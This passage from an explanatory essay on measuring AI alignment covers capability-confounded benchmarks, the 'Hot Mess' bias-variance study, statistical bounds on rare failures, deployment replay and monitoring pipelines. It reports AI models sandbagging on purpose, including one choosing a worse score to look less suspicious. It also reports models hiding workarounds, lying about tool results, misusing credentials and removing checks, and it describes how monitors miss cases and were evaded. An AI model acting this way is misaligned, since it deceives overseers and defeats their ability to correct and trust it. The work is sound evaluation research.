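With invented values of $\sigma_c = 2$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, the correlation is 0.89. If the researcher looks only at models of similar ability, so that $\sigma_c$ falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the test responds to propensity exactly as before. Ren and colleagues used a very wide range of models, with capability scores from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A benchmark with a correlation of 80% across that range could still be informative about two leading models of nearly equal ability.

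Developers could try to correct for capability by predicting each model's safety score from its capability and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. But if more capable models really are better aligned, this would also subtract part of the alignment they want to measure. The method also works badly for a new model that is more capable than all the others, because its score has to be predicted from data on less capable models.

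Another is to hold the model fixed and compare it with and without a particular safety technique. That shows what the technique does but cannot rank two different models. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. They would rather design capability out of the measure, and their best example is calibration. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are, splits into two parts:

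$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Calibration error measures the gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right when it states that confidence. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says 90%, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), so the Brier score makes the more knowledgeable model look better calibrated when it isn't. Among the chat models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

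This works because calibration has an exact definition that separates it from accuracy. Nobody has a comparable formula for splitting a score on reckless behaviour, for example, into what the model tried to do and how well it understood the situation. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures alignment, since a benchmark that scored models by coin toss would also have almost no correlation.

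### Mistakes and intentions

If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, it may have misread an instruction, or it may have known that the customer wanted to keep them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for an answer in how consistently a model fails. They give the same model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

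Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one run to the next. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one that scatters its answers has mostly variance. Over a set of questions $q_i$, they define

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

which runs from 0, where every failure is consistent, to 1, where none is. They associate bias with systematic pursuit of the wrong objective and variance with something more like an industrial accident.

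Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer and could have explained this result, so the researchers also split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same. The same pattern held when they split coding runs by number of actions.

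The effect of model size was less consistent. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep pursuing it over many steps. The researchers expect advanced AI systems to cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour more often than through steady pursuit of an unwanted goal.

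Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the researchers switch between their technical definition and the everyday meaning. A commenter on RobertM's post wondered how models could be getting less coherent when the industry is measuring their progress at staying coherent over longer tasks. Both can be true because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error falls from 20 points to 5 while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Variance has then fallen from 10 points to 4 and bias from 10 points to 1, so the model is more reliable in both respects.

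A bigger difficulty for anyone trying to identify intent is that consistent failures can be innocent and inconsistent ones deliberate. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues use squared error on each unit test, an automatic check that the code either passes or fails. If the code passes a given test with probability $p$, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

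and the share due to variance is simply $p$. A model that slips up at random in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test. A model that deliberately sabotages one run out of ten gets 0.9 too. A third model that honestly misreads the specification in the same way every time gets 0, the value associated with systematic misalignment.

The experiments also gave misaligned goals little chance to appear. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with definite right answers, because bias has no meaning without a target, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were sound. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if a developer trained a model on a badly specified objective. Such training is one of the main ways a model might acquire unwanted goals, so we can learn little from their results about how common those goals will be. RobertM goes further and argues that the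 experiments could not have justified conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results.

Other critics dispute the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the relevant results could have an explanation unrelated to the models themselves. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the single measure combines at least three mechanisms, each with its own remedy.

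Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, told critics that he trusts simple definitions and measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems. One objection was that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be highly "incoherent" but might still pursue goals contrary to people's interests. He answered that this seemed a much better position to be in. He is right if the bias stays small in the situations that matter. A model that behaves well on exam questions but badly when it has access to a company's servers would still have a small bias on the exam.

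The analysis does suggest that combining several attempts can reduce occasional failures, whatever their cause, at least when a developer can run a task several times before acting on the result. Averaging answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 tested, and left bias unchanged. Averaging can't reverse an action such as a deletion, and it doesn't reveal why the failures happened.

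### Low scores that may be deliberate

A model can also deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which is called sandbagging. This makes a propensity look like a lack of capability. In one exercise, Anthropic instructed copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to show odd behaviours and ran its automated audit on them without human help. The audit caught the behaviour in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a form of sandbagging on research, which an observer could mistake for ordinary weakness.

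Sandbagging matters most in tests of covert capability, which is a model's ability to act against its developer's wishes without being noticed. A misaligned model would have a reason to do badly on these tests, since a low score would reassure the developer. Anthropic had to consider this possibility in April 2026, when Mythos Preview scored below the older and generally weaker Opus 4.6 on two of them. In one, each model had to keep a password secret while another AI model tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models could do so reliably, but Opus 4.6 did best. In the other, each model had to take a harmless action at a specified low rate, and Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

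Anthropic called the results surprising but judged sandbagging unlikely. On the password test, a turn-by-turn analysis showed that Mythos Preview did as well as the other models or slightly better in most situations. Like Opus 4.5, it was weaker against one kind of attack. Anthropic would expect sandbagging by a model at this level to be less precise than this. On the other test, reviewers read many transcripts and found that all the models tended to second-guess themselves when their own procedure told them to act. The older models sometimes acted anyway, and Mythos Preview scored lower because it did so much less often.

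A third group of tests asked models to complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors in some respects. On one test, the success rate in cases with long written reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. Scores on these tests have followed a plausible trend from one generation to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to keep its scores in line with that trend. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could do this, especially without writing down any reasoning about it.

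The one exception came from a separate test of AI research skills, where Mythos Preview produced several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a worse one to look less suspicious. This is a single transcript, and the model seems to have been hiding a shortcut rather than a long-term plan. Still, it shows that the model will sometimes lower its score to affect how a result looks. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined the evaluations, but was less confident than it had been for earlier models.

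Part of Anthropic's argument is circular. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could fake weakness so plausibly without leaving traces, but the tests were meant to measure how well the model can avoid leaving traces. The transcript reviews are better evidence because they offer a specific, ordinary explanation for the low scores. They would be less convincing for a model that could do more of its thinking without writing it down.

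Developers can also try to get a model to perform better. Anthropic searched for prompts that would raise the success rate on one of the secret-task tests and found no significant improvement. It also tested a version of the model it had trained to refuse fewer harmful requests, which did no better. The original model's low score was therefore probably not due to reluctance to do something harmful, but this training presumably wouldn't remove other motives for failing.

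The usual next step is to train the model on the task itself, in the hope that a model that has been holding back will stop. The result is harder to interpret for concealment than for, say, chemistry questions. Training a model to evade a monitor could teach it the skill, so a higher score afterwards would not show that the model had been hiding it. Anthropic suggests training a hidden goal into the model and then watching how well the model conceals it during ordinary work. The prompt would no longer contain the secret, and the model would have fewer signs that it was being tested.

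### Better conduct and more harm

A developer with a perfect measure of what a model tries to do still would not know how much harm to expect. Anthropic makes this point by comparing Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. The danger of harder climbs can more than cancel out the guide's extra caution, and the company's best-aligned model was likewise probably its riskiest.

Mythos Preview had more freedom than earlier models and could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. It was also better at hacking, and therefore at getting around restrictions. When it misbehaved, it was usually taking reckless measures to finish a difficult job. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of the model, before some of the most effective changes to its training, so the released model behaved better than those incidents suggest. Anthropic still rated the overall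 risk as higher than for previous models, though "very low".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two trends can coexist. The expected number of harms is

$$H = N \times a \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $a$ the share of tasks in which the model attempts something harmful, and $s$ the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
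| Harmful attempts per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful attempts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Harms | 10 | 50 |

The new model attempts harm a tenth as often per task as the old one and makes half as many attempts in total, but it causes five times as much harm. Its attempts are ten times as likely to succeed, which exactly offsets its lower attempt rate, so both models cause one harm per 100,000 tasks. The total rises from 10 harms to 50 only because the new model does more tasks. The developer decides how much work to give the model, so the larger total is partly a result of that decision. The new model also does five times as many useful tasks, and a fair comparison would have to count that in its favour.

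The developer could bring the total back to 10 by cutting the attempt rate to 1 in 50,000, adding safeguards that reduce the success rate to 2%, or going back to 1,000,000 tasks. Only cutting the attempt rate would make the model better aligned. Reporting the factors separately is therefore better than correcting a single alignment score for capability. Anthropic does something similar, in words rather than numbers, when it assesses the risk that its model would attempt harmful actions separately from the risk that those actions would succeed.

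However, the factors are not fully independent. Suppose the old model becomes better at judging its chances and gives up 900 of its 1,000 attempts, all of which would have failed. It now makes 100 attempts in a million tasks, and 10 of them succeed. Its attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 and its success rate of 10% now match the new model's. The attempt rate fell tenfold because the model learned to predict which attempts would fail, but it is just as willing to do harm as before.

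Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could pick good opportunities for covert action by telling it to attempt a secret second task only when confident of escaping notice. On one set of tests, the best-performing prompt led the model to attempt only one of the tasks, and it succeeded in about 35% of those attempts, a much higher rate than before. On another set, the same prompt reduced both the number of attempts and the success rate. The first result may have been luck, or the first set may have made it easier for the model to judge its chances. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably pick good opportunities. Once a model can, a drop in attempts will be weaker evidence that its intentions have improved.

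### Why a clean record depends on what a model can hide

Developers also count only the attempts they notice. If a model hides some of its attempts, the observed rate is too low, and if it hides all of them, the observed rate is zero. An observed rate of zero is therefore evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed to achieve it.

Anthropic relies on this reasoning for its earlier models. It believes Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably hidden coherent unwanted goals over a very large number of uses. If they had been pursuing such goals, warning signs should have appeared after release, and none did. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that its development methods do not tend to produce dangerous goals. It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

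Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview found no unknown dangerous propensities, and Anthropic considers three explanations. The model may have none, it may have hidden them, or the tests and trial use may never have triggered them clearly enough to notice. Anthropic considers hiding unlikely because the model seems too poor at keeping secrets and at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. This judgement about alignment therefore depends on a measurement of capability, which sandbagging could distort.

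Some evidence is less exposed to this problem. Mythos Preview does better at mathematics and programming when it reasons in writing, and a model has no obvious motive to fake its results on ordinary mathematics problems. If it also needs written reasoning for complicated misbehaviour, its developers have a chance to spot the misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. Anthropic assumes that the model gets little help from elaborate reasoning it leaves out, but not that the written reasoning is complete. A technical error weakens this evidence somewhat. In about 8% of training episodes, the process that assigned rewards could see the model's written reasoning, which may have taught the model to change what it writes. Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect.

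The secret-keeping tests may also underestimate how well models can keep secrets. In most of them, the prompt contains the information the model must hide, and this may be easier to let slip than a goal the model acquired in training. None of the tests reproduces the harmful actions that Anthropic worries about most.

A model's limited ability to act covertly is less reassuring when its misalignment depends on context. If a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances, it has nothing to hide during an audit, because it behaves well there. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies more on monitoring the model's real work inside the company, which is more likely to include those circumstances.

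An audit for hidden goals becomes less informative as models get better at concealing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit catches 95 of 100 misaligned models that are bad at keeping secrets. A clean result is then strong evidence of alignment, though how much it should raise a developer's confidence also depends on how likely misalignment seemed beforehand. If the next generation is better at keeping secrets and the same audit catches only 40 of 100, then 60 misaligned models pass. If it catches none, every model passes, aligned or not, and a clean result provides no evidence of alignment. A clean result looks the same to the developer in all three cases, so the developer has to measure how well each new model can conceal its goals before it can know how strong the evidence is.

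## What testing can show about rare failures

How much a clean record shows also depends on how many chances the model had to fail. Suppose a developer measures alignment by how often the model commits one kind of failure, such as deleting files against instructions. Even if the developer could spot every failure, a test with none would only rule out failure rates above a certain limit, which gets lower as the number of trials increases.

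### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of a failure on one task. If the tasks are independent of each other, the model completes $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would produce such a clean run only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

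$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure in the $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview had about 2,300 sessions. If a model completed that many sessions without a failure, and they were a fair sample of its work, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.13%. At that rate, the model would fail 13,000 times in ten million tasks. The true rate could be far lower, but 2,300 sessions are too few to tell.

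| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 13,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.00043% | 43 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To show that a failure rate is below one in ten million, a developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure. Many kinds of failure don't require a bound that low. Thirteen thousand flattering answers in ten million tasks would be a nuisance, but 13,000 acts of sabotage could be a disaster. Developers want the lowest bounds for severe failures, so those failures require the most trials.

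### Trials that count for less

The rule assumes that each trial is a separate chance to fail, but repeated runs of one scenario often aren't. Suppose a model always deletes files in one out of every thousand situations and never in the others. A developer who tests 2,300 different situations has a 90% chance of finding at least one where the model deletes files. Testing 23 situations a hundred times each takes the same number of sessions but gives only about a 2% chance.

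Most real failures lie between this extreme and pure chance. If a developer runs each scenario $m$ times, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different scenarios) to 1 (always identical). With 23 scenarios, a hundred runs each and an invented $\rho$ of 0.5, the 2,300 sessions are worth about 46, and the upper bound rises from 0.13% to about 6.5%. Anthropic's audit comes out much better, because it ran each of its 1,150 or so scenarios only twice. Its sessions are worth somewhere between 1,150 and 2,300 independent trials, so a clean result would give a bound of 0.26% at worst.

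The trials also have to resemble the model's real work. Many audit scenarios are more tempting than ordinary tasks, and if the model fails more readily in them, a clean audit gives a cautious upper estimate of how often it fails in ordinary work. This holds only for failures the scenarios can provoke. Anthropic found that its audit could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where early versions of Mythos Preview took their most reckless actions.

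A third assumption is that someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches a share $s$ of them, the developer sees failures at the rate $sp$, and the number of clean trials needed to show that the true rate is below $p$ becomes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{s\,p}$$

If a monitor catches only half of all failures, testers need twice as many trials, or 60 million instead of 30 million for a failure rate of one in ten million. This assumes that every failure is equally likely to get past the monitor. If the monitor catches nearly all careless deletions but no well-disguised ones, more trials won't help testers find the well-disguised ones.

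False alarms cause a different problem. If a judge model wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand (an invented figure), 30 million sessions produce about 30,000 false alarms. Someone then has to check whether the flagged sessions include the handful of real failures.

### An argument from aircraft software

Engineers had to deal with these numbers long before language models existed. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both papers were about software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. A typical target for such software was one failure per billion hours of operation.

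By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running continuously would still need more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish failure rates this low. They also rejected combining several separately written versions of a program as a way to establish them, because calculating the combined failure rate assumes that the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that they often fail on the same inputs.

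Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit in terms of belief. Suppose that someone has no prior opinion about the failure rate, treats all rates as equally plausible and then sees $t$ hours of failure-free operation. The probability of another $s$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

If a system has run for some time without failing, someone relying on testing alone should give it a one-half chance of running equally long again without failing. The same reasoning applies approximately to tasks. After 2,300 clean tasks, that person should put the chance that the next 2,300 will also be clean at about one half, and the chance of ten million clean tasks at about one in 4,300. Other evidence, such as mathematical proof or a good record with similar products, can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

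Not all of this applies to language models. Tests of a chat model are cheap and can run side by side, so a large developer may be able to test 30 million short replies. But 30 million one-hour tasks would take about four months if the developer ran 10,000 at a time (an invented figure). Anthropic had six weeks between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its release to outside partners, and it adjusted the training several times during that period. Strictly speaking, each adjustment produces a new model, so the count of tests has to start again.

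In other ways, language models are harder to test than flight software. Their failures can be harder to notice than a crash, because a misleading report may look like a good one. People also keep finding new uses for language models, while an airliner's software runs under much the same conditions year after year. However, the 1993 argument applies only when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If a company can accept one failure in 100,000 tasks, 300,000 trials without a failure are enough.

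A language model picks its words partly at random, so a developer can also estimate how likely it was to fail on a question that it happened to answer well. The developer can ask the same question many times or read off the probabilities the model assigns to different words. A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so a passed test shows little about how close it came to failing.

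### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The method relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour.

1. They collect test queries from the same source as the queries the model will face in use.
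2. They estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each query. Sampling many answers works but is expensive, so in most experiments they instead computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer.
3. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
4. They take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation between a score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
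5. They extend the line. For a deployment of $n$ queries, they read off the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If the line holds, $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

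As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about once in 49 tries. A developer who asked each of 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

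Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they would falsely reassure a developer, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

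Requests for weapons instructions test a model's resistance to misuse more than its own inclinations. Jones and colleagues also ran experiments closer to alignment. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job). Under these prompts, a model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast what fraction of system prompts would make the model prefer the bad option, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's choice on such a question might not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

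An error of a factor of ten is tolerable if the alternative is no estimate. The method makes better use of each query than the rule of three does, because it uses how risky the query is as well as whether the model failed. But the test queries must still come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. The method also assumes that the risk rises smoothly towards the worst queries. Models that misbehave only after a trigger phrase, like one that Betley and colleagues trained, break that assumption. If none of the test queries contains the trigger, the ten worst may all look harmless, and a line fitted to them would greatly underestimate the real risk.

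### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by reusing conversations people have already had with its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. They draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
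2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions labels each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

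They tried this on three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates in real use, and most were within a factor of two to five. Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range:

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
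| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. Changes in what users were asking caused fewer problems. They estimate that if the replay had matched the live system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

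The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows which ones are common can achieve a high correlation. A fairer test is to compare the replay method with a forecast that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay method beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed, coming closer than the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also predicted the direction of such changes better than OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts, with 12 of 13 right against 7 of 13.

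The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the replay system and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so a lie that it tends to overlook is missing from both sets of labels. The comparison therefore tests whether replay predicts what the grader will find, not whether the grader finds everything.

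Agents that use tools are harder to replay. Each command a coding agent runs needs a response, and running an unreleased model's commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tool's response. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge model, asked to pick the real continuation out of a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

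In the same setting, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in replayed sessions and in real ones. Comparing these rates is a weaker test than forecasting a new model's behaviour, and the correlation of 0.91 was measured in chat. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may notice flaws in a simulation that the judge missed and change its behaviour.

Replay makes the trials more representative, but it still needs a great many of them. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of 700,000 real conversations to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. To have a 95% chance of catching all of them, each must turn up about 20 times on average, which gives a threshold of

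$$\frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.00286\%$$

or one conversation in 35,000. The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower for the same number of conversations, but it assumes that one instance is enough to notice a failure that nobody was looking for. The audit found no new kind, so anything new was probably rarer than one in 35,000. A failure just below that threshold could still happen 285 times in ten million conversations.

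If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing a single case. Before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen quick checks, including a replay of a week of real prompts from its coding agents. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic's reasons for this include the rarity of the worst behaviour, the difficulty of simulating very long sessions, and the small group of people with access.

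### Looking where failures are likely

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. They say this could build on existing work on rare failures, including work by Jones and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

Testing only the situations where a failure is most likely can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. Suppose such blocked tasks make up 1% of the model's work (an invented figure). If a developer runs $n$ blocked tasks without a failure, the rate among them is below $3/n$, and their contribution to the overall rate is below $0.01 \times 3/n$.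 Getting that contribution below one in ten million takes 300,000 trials, instead of the 30 million needed when sampling from all the model's work. But these trials don't measure the failure rate in the other 99% of the work. The developer has to assume that the failure doesn't happen there or test for it separately, and needs some other reason to believe that it picked the right 1%.

Developers can also search for failures directly. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way, and made up replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can reveal failures that would take years to appear in ordinary use, but finding a failure doesn't show how often it would occur. Jones and colleagues note that a failure found this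 way may be too rare ever to come up in practice, and a search can also miss failures that do matter.

### Fewer than two in a million

Developers can also count failures in real use, where there is no simulation for the model to recognise. Anthropic did this and reported that less than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's completions involved dishonest or concealed workarounds. Even if a developer finds no failures, it takes 1.5 million completions to support a bound of 0.0002%.

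Anthropic's system card attributes the clearly dishonest behaviour to earlier versions of the model and reports no clear case in the final one. That is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much the final version had been used. If it had produced a million completions (an invented figure), zero cases would still be compatible with a rate of three in a million, which is above the published ceiling for its predecessors.

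The numerator includes only cases that passed a series of filters. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the model's output and flags around 1% of the traffic it monitors. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, summarises the rest and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 sessions a week. Suppose ten million completions (an invented figure) went through these filters in a month. The first stage would flag 100,000 and the second would leave 5,000, of which the researchers would read about 200. A rate of 0.0002% would be 20 of the ten million completions. Software therefore does most of the searching, and a case that it ranks too low is never counted.

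Anthropic tested parts of this process. One monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about misbehaving, and 96% of sessions chosen for their stealth from an existing test. To check the second stage for the other monitor, the company planted five sessions in a day's traffic, and the second stage caught four. Because the sample was so small, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. If the process caught 72% of cases at the first stage and 80% of those at the second, the ceiling of two in a million would rise to about 3.5 in a million. If the second stage caught only 28%, the ceiling would be about ten in a million. These corrections are rough because the two shares come from different monitors.

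An average catch rate is also least reliable for concealment. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found a strategy that got past it almost every time. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview unlikely to discover such weaknesses by itself, and the monitor caught 14 of 15 variations of attacks that a model had written. Some cases escaped for more ordinary reasons. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous behaviour.

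The rate of dishonesty or concealment is a share of all completions, including the many in which the model met no obstacle and had nothing to hide. Someone whose agent has just broken a rule would rather know how often it hides doing so. Anthropic reports that the model tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. If both rates were at their upper limits, about one in fifty of those attempts would have involved dishonesty or concealment. The real share could be higher or lower, because either rate could be below its limit.

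Failure rates also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic says that clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, its coding tool. A transcript usually contains many completions, so this is a stricter claim than two in a million completions, though it covers a narrower kind of behaviour and only one product. Anthropic says the rate may be higher in settings where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious to the model.

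The monitoring covered the work of most of Anthropic's own staff, with the tools they had at the time. It left out reinforcement learning, most test sessions and a large part of the less common kinds of use. One of Anthropic's own experiments shows how a new tool could bring out a failure that hadn't occurred before. The company trained a model that put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic's staff weren't using such a set-up, so the model would have done them no harm, and its failure count would have stayed at zero, until somebody introduced a tool that worked this way. The monitoring did catch the behaviour when it occurred.

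Longer tasks are more likely to involve dishonesty or concealment, even if the rate per completion stays the same. At a rate of two in a million completions, about one in a hundred tasks of 5,000 completions (an invented length) would involve one or the other, compared with about one in a thousand tasks of 500. The rate per completion could also rise, because a longer task gives the model more chances to run into an obstacle, and once it has taken a forbidden shortcut, it has something to conceal for the rest of the task.

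## How far a clean assessment should raise confidence

Counting failures gives a developer little information about goals that a model has not yet acted on. For those, alignment confidence has to be a degree of belief, the probability that the model has no hidden unwanted goals. An audit that finds no sign of such goals should raise that probability by the amount Bayes' rule gives. A result can be clean in this sense even if the audit finds other faults, such as Mythos Preview's recklessness.

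### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let $\pi$ be the prior, which is the probability before the audit that the model has hidden goals. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the audit flags a model with no such goals. After a clean result,

$$P(\text{hidden goals} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

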